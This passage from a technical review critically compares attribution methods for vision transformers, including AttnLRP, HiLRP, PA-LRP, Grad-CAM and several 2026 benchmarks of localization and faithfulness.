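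### HiLRP's four rules

Nishankar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the two rules while developing HiLRP, which extends relevance propagation to vision transformers that use windows, multiple resolutions or other changes to attention. They sorted the operations in these networks into four types.

| Type of operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value matrices | Divide relevance in proportion to the terms, with extra weight on positive ones |
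| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting heads, shifting windows | Copy the relevance |

If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps. A new design therefore needs no new derivation if it uses only these operations. Swin, for example, shrinks its grid by joining four neighbouring tokens into one long vector (a rearrangement), normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix (a linear map). A state-space model, which mixes tokens through a recurrence, would need a fifth rule.

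HiLRP uses the value-path rule for the product of attention weights and values. In an ablation, this rule kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. On ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. Nishankar and colleagues accept the value-path rule's worse localization because they consider a map that loses so much relevance a "contrast-enhanced heuristic".

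That judgement seems too harsh. The missing relevance goes to the softmax's constant term, but constant terms in linear layers also absorb relevance, and Nishankar and colleagues tolerate that loss in their own proofs. The disagreement is about which constant terms may absorb relevance, and conservation alone can't determine that.

### Maps with the wrong total that look right

Nishankar and colleagues also applied AttnLRP to five designs that its rules only partly cover, using ordinary gradients for the rest. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a product that takes less computation, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention. The table shows the sum of the pixel scores divided by the class score, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

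| Model | AttnLRP with missing rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

In the faulty AttnLRP maps, the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the labelled object in 80 to 98% of images. Looking at the maps would therefore not reveal that the calculation had failed, which is a good reason to check total relevance against the output. The failures are weaker evidence against AttnLRP's own rules, because they occurred where the software had no rule to apply.

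HiLRP's totals are also far from 1. On two of the five models, it kept less relevance than the 0.29 for which Nishankar and colleagues criticise the softmax rule, though the two measurements may not be directly comparable. Nishankar and colleagues explain that HiLRP conserves relevance between tokens but loses it in the first layers, where the gamma rule gives positive terms extra weight. That makes the loss easier to locate, but a pixel score of 2 out of 10 still can't be read as a fifth of the prediction. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends on the gamma rule's setting, which the theory doesn't determine.

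### How a normalisation layer produces a zero

The zeros come from normalisation layers that the software handles with ordinary gradients. For example, if a layer divides each token by its length, the token (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The target in this example is the first entry, 0.6.

| Entry of the token | Gradient | Gradient×input | Gradient×input, length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
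| 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.096 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0.6 |

As with LayerNorm, scaling the token leaves the layer's output unchanged. The gradient×input scores sum to the rate at which the target changes as the token is scaled, so their sum must be zero. The individual scores aren't zero, so the map still has a highest point and can look sensible.

Holding the divisor constant prevents this, but the software can miss a layer. Nishankar and colleagues had this problem with timm, a widely used library of image models. Some of its normalisation layers are variants with their own code, so changing the standard layer does not affect them, and no error appears. HiLRP changes each variant separately and stops if any normalisation runs without the change.

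Inside a transformer block, the residual connection carries relevance around the normalisation layers. No connection bypasses the normalisation layer in Swin's patch merging or the one just before the classifier, so if the attribution method misses either, all the relevance is lost. An SAE feature in the middle of a standard vision transformer depends on neither layer. Missing a normalisation layer inside a block would instead remove relevance from information that moved between patches, and the remaining total could look plausible.

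The choice of target can also make gradient×input scores add up to zero. This happens with the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, because it doesn't change when the image's vector gets longer. Nishankar and colleagues hold the lengths constant there too. An SAE feature's activation does change with the length of the token's vector, so it doesn't need this correction.

### Relevance that goes to positions

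Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, locate a different loss at the very start of the network. Each token that enters the first layer is the sum of a content vector E, computed from the patch, and a position vector P. Earlier methods, they argue, keep only the relevance of E and so break conservation. Their method, PA-LRP, applies the epsilon rule to the addition, which gives each entry of the position vector

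R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) × R(P + E)

In DeiT models, the position vectors received 17% of the relevance in the Tiny version, 22% in Small and 9% in Base.

Whether this breaks conservation depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues counted the sum of content and position as the input when they checked their totals, so no relevance was lost at this step. Bakish and colleagues also construct a small model in which the output depends only on position and existing methods give every token a score of zero. They call this unfaithful, but zero is the correct score for the effect of each token's content, because content doesn't affect the output in that model.

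Their final map doesn't conserve relevance either, because it adds up only the positive scores for each patch's content and position. If an entry has a content value of 3, a position value of −1 and a relevance of 2, the rule assigns 3 to content and −1 to position. The map keeps only the 3, which is more than the entry's relevance of 2.

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP by removing pixels in two orders and measuring accuracy for the class the model had predicted. Accuracy should stay high when the least relevant pixels go first and fall quickly when the most relevant go first.

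| DeiT model | Least relevant first, AttnLRP | Least relevant first, PA-LRP | Most relevant first, AttnLRP | Most relevant first, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

PA-LRP did better by an average of 4.0 points when the least relevant pixels were removed first. When the most relevant were removed first, it did worse in three of the six comparisons (which include those for the labelled class), but by no more than 1.2 points.

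Restoring the missing relevance may not have caused the gains. Hiding a patch's pixels leaves its position vector in place, so the test doesn't remove the input that PA-LRP newly credits. Bakish and colleagues note that the position scores spread over whole objects, while AttnLRP highlights a few patches. A map that covers the whole object would do better when the least relevant pixels are removed first, whatever the reason for its coverage.

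For an effective receptive field, leaving out the position vectors is reasonable if the aim is to find the visual content that activated a feature. Including them makes more sense if the feature depends on where something is. Newer models that encode positions inside the attention scores need a further rule. That rule works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, which it does with AttnLRP but not with the value-path rule.

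### The same function with different scores

Conservation also doesn't determine how to divide a product's relevance among its factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the function x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. AttnLRP's rule gives each factor of a product half the relevance, so each input's relevance depends on which two numbers the network multiplies first.

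| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both AttnLRP maps conserve relevance, but they rank x₁ and x₃ in opposite orders. Because the two networks give the same output for every input, AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found such a violation in older versions of relevance propagation by rearranging ReLUs.

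Leave-one-out, or occlusion, satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the network's outputs. You et al. use it as their reference for what each input contributed. However, it doesn't conserve relevance. Setting any of the three factors to zero removes the whole output of 24, so the scores add up to 72. A method therefore can't both match leave-one-out exactly and conserve relevance on this function.

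In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the product of queries and keys and the multiplication by the values, so the order of multiplication is fixed. To test whether this order affects relevance scores, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits, then computed its products in both orders. The outputs were the same, but AttnLRP's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both orders, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

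This network classifies images, but it treats single pixels as tokens and reached only 85% accuracy on an easy task. It is closer to EfficientViT, which also lacks a softmax, than to CLIP or DINOv2. For CLIP and DINOv2, the objection shows that AttnLRP's equal split is a convention, but not how much the convention distorts a map.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

In their main comparison of AttnLRP with the value-path rule, You and colleagues used BERT, a text model, on two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (long reviews). They measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out. They also removed words least relevant first, then most relevant first, and took the gap between the results, where a larger gap means a better ranking.

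| Reviews | Measure | AttnLRP | Value-path rule | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| SST | Gap | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | Correlation | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Gap | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

The value-path rule agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, but the two rules were almost level on IMDB. You et al. blame the softmax rule, which approximates the softmax for small changes in the attention scores, whereas removing a word can change them a lot. However, the value-path rule also drops the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

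The last column is a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer, since leave-one-out ranked words worse than both rules did, and much worse on IMDB. Long reviews often repeat the same opinion, and leave-one-out misses repeated evidence in text, as it does in images.

The best choice may also vary by layer. When You and colleagues used the value-path rule only in layers 3 to 12 of BERT's 12 layers, the correlation on SST was 0.53 and the gap rose to 0.95, higher than when they used either rule in every layer. The gap varied irregularly with the number of layers using the value-path rule, so this combination may not work as well on other data.

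### The choice of rule for effective receptive fields

CLIP ViT-L/14 uses standard attention, so the failures on Swin and the other redesigned models don't undermine Kim and colleagues' choice of AttnLRP for instance-specific effective receptive fields (iERFs). The failures would matter to anyone who trained an SAE on one of the redesigned models.

The softmax does lose relevance in CLIP, but the total has little meaning for these maps anyway, because the SAE encoder has an offset and Kim and colleagues take the l2-norm of each token's scores. The argument that scores which conserve relevance are shares of the target is therefore no reason to prefer either rule here.

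The comparison with leave-one-out raises a more relevant doubt about whether AttnLRP is better than its closest alternative, the simpler value-path rule. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on vision transformers and language models, but they found the value-path rule almost as good on standard vision transformers. Lee and Millan Arias got a similar result with DynamicLRP on ViT-B/16. They skipped the softmax, sent relevance only through the final product in each attention block, and matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 on a test that removes patches in both orders. Both results are for class scores. Han and colleagues ran their insertion test on SAE features but did not include the value-path rule, so AttnLRP may be the best method they tried without being better than that rule.

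Leave-one-out could help compare the two rules on features. One could hide each patch in turn, except the one where the feature fires, and correlate the effects on the feature with each rule's iERFs.

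## How the methods rank on image classifiers

AttnLRP's reputation for faithfulness comes from Achtibat and colleagues' 2024 tests, which used it to explain a model's predictions, not its internal features. Several 2026 studies compared more methods on image classifiers, but their rankings conflict, partly because they test two different properties. Localization tests check whether a map highlights the labelled object, while faithfulness tests check whether removing what the map highlights changes the prediction. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map will highlight the snow and therefore score badly on localization.

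### The Pointing Game and Grad-CAM

The most common localization test is the Pointing Game. A method's score is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel of its map falls inside the object's bounding box. Nishankar and colleagues ran the test on HiLRP and 14 other methods across 10 networks, using 100 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The table shows some of the results for two standard vision transformers and for EfficientViT-B2, which has no softmax.

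| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 | not defined |

With 100 images, a score of 0.78 has a margin of error of about 0.08. Grad-CAM's lead over AttnLRP on ViT-B is therefore probably real, but AttnLRP's leads over occlusion, RISE and HiLRP could be due to chance. AttnLRP's score on EfficientViT-B2 comes from an incomplete version of the method, which uses ordinary gradients where AttnLRP has no propagation rule.

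HiLRP had the highest average score across architectures, as Nishankar and colleagues report. Their table shows its lowest score on plain ViT-B, although they say it scored lowest on MobileViT. LIME's scores varied less than HiLRP's across the eight transformers (0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 to 0.98), although they credit HiLRP with the smallest spread.

Grad-CAM, which leads on ViT-B, comes from work on convolutional networks. It reads the features in a late layer and weights each channel by its average gradient. If A_k is the map of channel k over the patch grid and f is the class score, then

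α_k = average over positions of ∂f / ∂A_k

map = ReLU( sum over k of α_k × A_k )

In the three-patch example, A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0 and gradients of 0.80, 0.20 and 1.00. With only one channel, Grad-CAM multiplies each value by the average gradient, 0.67, which gives 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The order is right, but A scores only twice as high as B because every position gets the same weight, however much attention it received.

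A more serious limitation is that Grad-CAM does not trace features back to the image. It shows only which late tokens carry features that matter for the class. Activation maps share this weakness, which matters because a late token can hold information from elsewhere in the image.

### What the Pointing Game rewards

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks and measured the Pointing Game score of a random map. ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, and their bounding boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so the random map scored 0.61. On ViT-B, integrated gradients and attention rollout scored barely higher than the random map, and on EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored lower.

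The two studies explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. According to the HiLRP paper, EfficientViT's attention leaves no final grid of features to read. In the controlled benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as Swin's, and they suggest instead that EfficientViT spreads its features too evenly over the grid. Feature strength varied between positions about half as much as in Swin (0.29 compared with 0.56), although they measured this on only 20 images. The second explanation is more convincing, because without a grid Grad-CAM could not have produced the maps that both studies scored.

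A stricter test in the controlled benchmark measures the share of a map's total attribution that lies inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the three networks where its Pointing Game score was perfect. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of using boxes. This is fair across all the networks, but Grad-CAM still led clearly on ViT-B/16, with 0.56 compared with 0.40 for VarGrad and SmoothGrad. The researchers did not run this test on AttnLRP.

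In the HiLRP study, Nishankar and colleagues ran an even simpler check by scoring a fixed blob in the centre of the frame, which depends on neither the image nor the network. It beat every real method on two localization measures, average precision and overlap with the object. On photographs like these, a high score on either measure is therefore not evidence that an attribution map reflects the model.

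The controlled benchmark doesn't independently confirm the HiLRP results. The two papers share a first author, and most of their Pointing Game scores are identical to two decimals, although one reports using 100 images and the other 1,000. AttnLRP's score on ViT-B is one of the few that differ, at 0.78 in the HiLRP study and 0.83 in the benchmark.

### A grid of four pictures

Wróbel and colleagues used a localization test that is harder to pass by highlighting the middle of the image. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, computed an attribution map for one class, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on that class's photograph. A map that ignores the class would score 25% on average. They made 500 grids from photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence. A second test used single photographs and measured the share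 of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box.

The table gives results in percent for a supervised ViT-B and for DINO, a transformer trained without labels, with a classifier added. The results come from the paper that introduced DAVE, a method that averages a corrected gradient over small changes to the image. "Chefer's LRP" is the 2020 method that combines relevance with attention gradients.

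| Method | ViT-B, grid | ViT-B, box | DINO, grid | DINO, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 56.0 | 33.1 | 70.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 58.5 | 37.0 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| Chefer's LRP | 55.0 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

The two tests gave very different results for LeGrad on DINO. Its maps found objects without distinguishing much between them. They came second on the box test but scored only 29% on the grid test, close to what a map would get by ignoring the class.

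SmoothGrad's rank also depends on the test. It had the best average rank in the controlled benchmark's Pointing Game but came last in three of this table's four columns. The Pointing Game uses only the brightest pixel, so a map can score well even when most of its attribution lies outside the target region.

The order of AttnLRP and Chefer's LRP depends on the test and the network. On the grid test, AttnLRP did better for ViT-B and DeiT III, and worse for DeiT-B and DINO. On the box test, Chefer's LRP scored higher on all four networks, by 20 points on ViT-B. Resolution could explain some of this gap. Chefer's LRP gives each patch one score, while AttnLRP gives positive and negative scores to individual pixels, and the test discards the negative ones. If two background pixels score 1 and −1, they cancel in their patch's total, but the test still counts the 1 as misplaced evidence. Summing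 AttnLRP's scores within each patch first would make the comparison fairer and bring AttnLRP closer to an effective receptive field, which usually scores whole patches.

The grid test still measures localization, and attention can move information between the four photographs, so some attribution outside the right one may be correct. To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels in order from least to most important. The class probability stayed highest with DAVE on ViT-B/16 and DeiT III. They published the curves without scores, and did not test removing the most important pixels first.

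### Removing patches in both orders

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) present BiCAM and test it in both orders. They designed the method to keep evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. For each patch, BiCAM takes the dot product of the patch's value vector with the gradient of the class score at the class token, then multiplies it by the attention weight. It sums the results over the heads and the last two-thirds of the layers, keeping negative scores.

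BiCAM also halves the attention scores before the softmax, so its map uses more even attention weights than the model did. In the three-patch example, this would score A 2.8 times as high as B, although A contributed four times as much.

Su and Luo removed each image's 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero. They did this in two orders, least important first and most important first. The score is the area under the curve for the first order minus the area for the second, so higher is better. AGCAM is an earlier method that combines attention with class-specific gradients. The overlap column shows how well the highlighted region matched the labelled object.

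| Method | ImageNet faithfulness | ImageNet overlap | VOC faithfulness | COCO faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer's LRP | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout overlapped better with ImageNet objects than Chefer's LRP did but was less faithful. The LRP maps covered only about a fifth of the object, but 91% of what they highlighted was on it. A map that highlights only a few decisive patches outlines the object poorly but can still explain the prediction well.

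Faithfulness and localization also conflict in the choice of BiCAM's settings. On VOC, dividing the attention scores by 3 instead of 2 raised faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered overlap from 0.37 to 0.21. Su and Luo chose 2, which favours localization. They made this choice on one of the datasets they used for the comparison, which may have helped BiCAM there. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM on ImageNet is small, and AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first.

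### Training a network on the test

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to produce maps that score well on the insertion and deletion tests. These tests depend on sorting pixels, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the sort with a smooth approximation that assigns each region partly to several ranks. This let them train the network through the classifier's output. Their method, AHA, needs one forward pass per image. An optional refinement takes three further training steps on the image being explained.

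The comparison covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each method's score is its insertion area minus its deletion area, averaged over black, grey and blurred reference images. ViT-CX and TIS are removal methods designed for vision transformers. MDA searches for the best patch order for each image, which took almost 14 seconds on ViT-B/16. The last column uses MDA's evaluation protocol, with 5,000 images that the model classified confidently, a black reference for deletion and a blurred one for insertion.

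| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16, MDA's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| ViT-CX | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| LeGrad | 0.40 | 0.36 | not tested |
| MDA | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| AHA | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| TIS | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Grad-CAM, the best localizer on plain ViT-B, came last by a wide margin in the main comparison on both networks. Under MDA's protocol, it scored nearly as well as integrated gradients and better than ViT-CX. MDA also ranked above TIS, reversing their order in the main comparison. That protocol changes both the images and the references, so the table doesn't show which change caused the reordering.

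Surprisingly, changing only the reference image between black, grey and blur did not change the order of the ten entries in Schinagl and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16. Picard and colleagues tried more references and got much less stable rankings, so three fairly ordinary references may be too few to reveal the instability.

AHA's scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because Schinagl and colleagues trained it on the quantity they then measured. They tried to prevent it from exploiting the test, for example by varying the size of the regions and penalising isolated peaks. AHA without refinement also came first on ROAD, a removal test that fills gaps with noisy interpolation, scoring 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS.

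More broadly, a high score on this test doesn't show that a map captures anything specific to the network it is supposed to explain. In Schinagl and colleagues' transfer experiment, an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, without any access to ViT-B/16, scored 0.65 when they used its maps to explain ViT-B/16. MDA scored 0.62, even though it had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16 directly. They point out that the two classifiers probably rely on similar evidence, so the transferred maps may be largely right.

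In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added to each, and it learned to rely on the circle. The AHA explainer, which they had trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The map moved towards the circle only after they refined it through the new classifier. A user who skipped this refinement could have been misled by a plausible map that explained the original classifier.

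### Why Faithfulness Correlation found nothing

In the HiLRP study, Nishankar and colleagues also ran Faithfulness Correlation, the random-replacement test that Šula used. Average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085 across 118 combinations of network and method, while scores for individual images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23, so they call the measure indistinguishable from noise. They say this is because the networks are so robust to masking that hiding an important region barely changes the output.

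The test settings are a more likely cause. The controlled benchmark, which reports the same range, replaced 224 pixels at a time and repeated this 20 times per image. A 16 by 16 patch has 256 pixels, so each step changed less than one patch's area and under half a percent of the image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, the same spread the benchmark reports, so the noise is little evidence about the networks. Šula's version of the test replaced 20 whole patches at a time, and TransMM then reached 0.31 on ImageNet.

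In the controlled benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues also converted all attributions to absolute values before scoring them. This counted pixels that lowered the class score as support for the class, which put methods with signed scores, such as AttnLRP and integrated gradients, at a disadvantage.

An average over many images is much less noisy than the result for one image, so comparing the averages with the spread for single images is also the wrong way to decide whether methods differ. The benchmark includes a better test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether the ranks agree across networks. It found no consistent order (p = 0.57). The researchers sensibly limit this conclusion to their settings, but the HiLRP paper treats it as a property of modern vision transformers.

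The benchmark's second faithfulness measure, Faithfulness Estimate, replaces 448 pixels at a time. On ViT-B/16, RISE scored 0.089, occlusion 0.079, AttnLRP −0.025 and rollout −0.120. The differences across networks were not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so these scores are little evidence against AttnLRP.

### Agreement with Shapley values

The HiLRP study compares attribution maps with Shapley values. Nishankar and colleagues divided each image into segments of similar pixels, estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orderings of the segments, and computed the rank correlation between these values and each map.

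| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

These scores come from 50 images and have 95% intervals of about ±0.06. On Swin and PVT, HiLRP and Grad-CAM are too close to separate, but both clearly beat the gradient methods. On EfficientViT, HiLRP does far better than Grad-CAM, which fails on both this measure and the Pointing Game.

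This is better evidence of faithfulness than any localization score, because Shapley values come from changing the image and measuring how the model's output changes. But it doesn't settle the ranking on standard vision transformers, since the comparison includes neither a plain ViT nor AttnLRP.

### The rankings side by side

The next table gives scores for ViT-B/16. The first two columns measure localization and the last two measure faithfulness. A dash means the study did not test the method.

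| Method | Nishankar and colleagues, Pointing Game | Wróbel and colleagues, grid | Su and Luo, removal in both orders | Schinagl and colleagues, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | – | – | 0.21 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | – |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.40 | – | 0.37 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.27 | – |
| DAVE | – | 0.60 | – | – |
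| Chefer's LRP | – | 0.55 | 0.34 | – |
| LeGrad | – | 0.48 | – | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | – | – | 0.37 | – |
| BiCAM | – | – | 0.38 | – |
| TIS | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| AHA with refinement | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two faithfulness columns report nearly the same test, because adding the most important patches first to a blank image produces the same pictures as removing the least important first, in reverse order. But the studies used different references and units of removal, so scores of 0.40 for LeGrad and 0.38 for BiCAM don't show that LeGrad is more faithful. No method appears in both columns, so the two rankings can't be checked against each other.

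Results are also easy to misread because one name can cover different methods or implementations. Su and Luo label their relevance baseline "LRP", but it is Chefer's method, so its score of 0.34 is not evidence about AttnLRP. Wu and colleagues' "LRP", which did poorly on the SaCo measure, used a value-path rule. Grad-CAM's results vary with the software and the layer used. When Nishankar and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat a test of how much maps change under tiny changes to the image, Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27.

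Every paper that introduces a method finds that method best on its main measure. This need not be deliberate, since researchers know how to configure their own method and tend to run the others with default settings. Wróbel and colleagues ran AttnLRP with default settings, although the best gamma setting depends on the model. Comparisons are more informative when the researchers have no stake in either method. Among those, the best-supported result is that AttnLRP beats integrated gradients. Wróbel and colleagues found this on all four of their networks in both localization tests, and the HiLRP study found it on both standard transformers. Mehri and colleagues, who were promoting LibraGrad, found the same on their deletion test.

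Attention rollout also does badly in work by separate groups. It was the least faithful method on all three of Su and Luo's datasets, and its Pointing Game scores on standard transformers were near or below chance.

Results are less consistent on how AttnLRP compares with methods that weight attention by its gradient. TransMM beat AttnLRP in Mehri and colleagues' deletion test, though on a slightly different set of models. In the grid test, AttnLRP ranked above Chefer's LRP in some cases and below it in others. None of the newer faithfulness comparisons with usable scores included AttnLRP, so they are not evidence for or against its lead in the 2024 results.
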